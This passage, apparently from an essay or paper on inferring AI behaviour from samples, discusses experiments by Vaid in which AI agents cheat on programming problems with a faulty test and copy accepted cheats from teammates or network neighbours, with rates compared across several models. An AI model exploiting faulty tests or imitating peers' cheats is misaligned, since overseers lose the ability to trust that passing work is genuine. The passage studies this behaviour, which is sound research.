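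The behaviour of agents in one team is also poor evidence about another team. Suppose that each agent in a team of four cheats independently with probability 0.33 in the first round. About a fifth of teams will start with an honest record, and the rest will have at least one accepted cheat. If the rates in the table then apply, about 4% of agents in the first group and 94% in the second will cheat in the next round. The overall rate of 76% describes neither group. As with the town that had one of two climates, a long record of one team would be little help in predicting teams of the other kind.

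Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated was 12% after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the rates measured in these networks did not carry over to a new task.

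The results show that a precise estimate from isolated agents can be badly wrong about the same model in a group. They do not show how often cheating would spread among agents in ordinary use, because all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test and the experimenter planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Another problem is that every copy of a model can change at once when its developer replaces it. People in a large population usually change at different times, so the population can stay steady while its members change. A million runs of the old version of a model may show very precisely how it behaves, but they are still evidence about only one model.

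The models in these experiments differed greatly. All five OpenAI models and two smaller open models cheated more often when they could see an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in another experiment that Vaid cites, an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

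If a learner treated the eight models as exchangeable, an IDM with s = 2 would give a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 that the next model is also more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat succeed. Even this forecast relies on exchangeability, which is doubtful because five of the eight models came from one company and the next may not.
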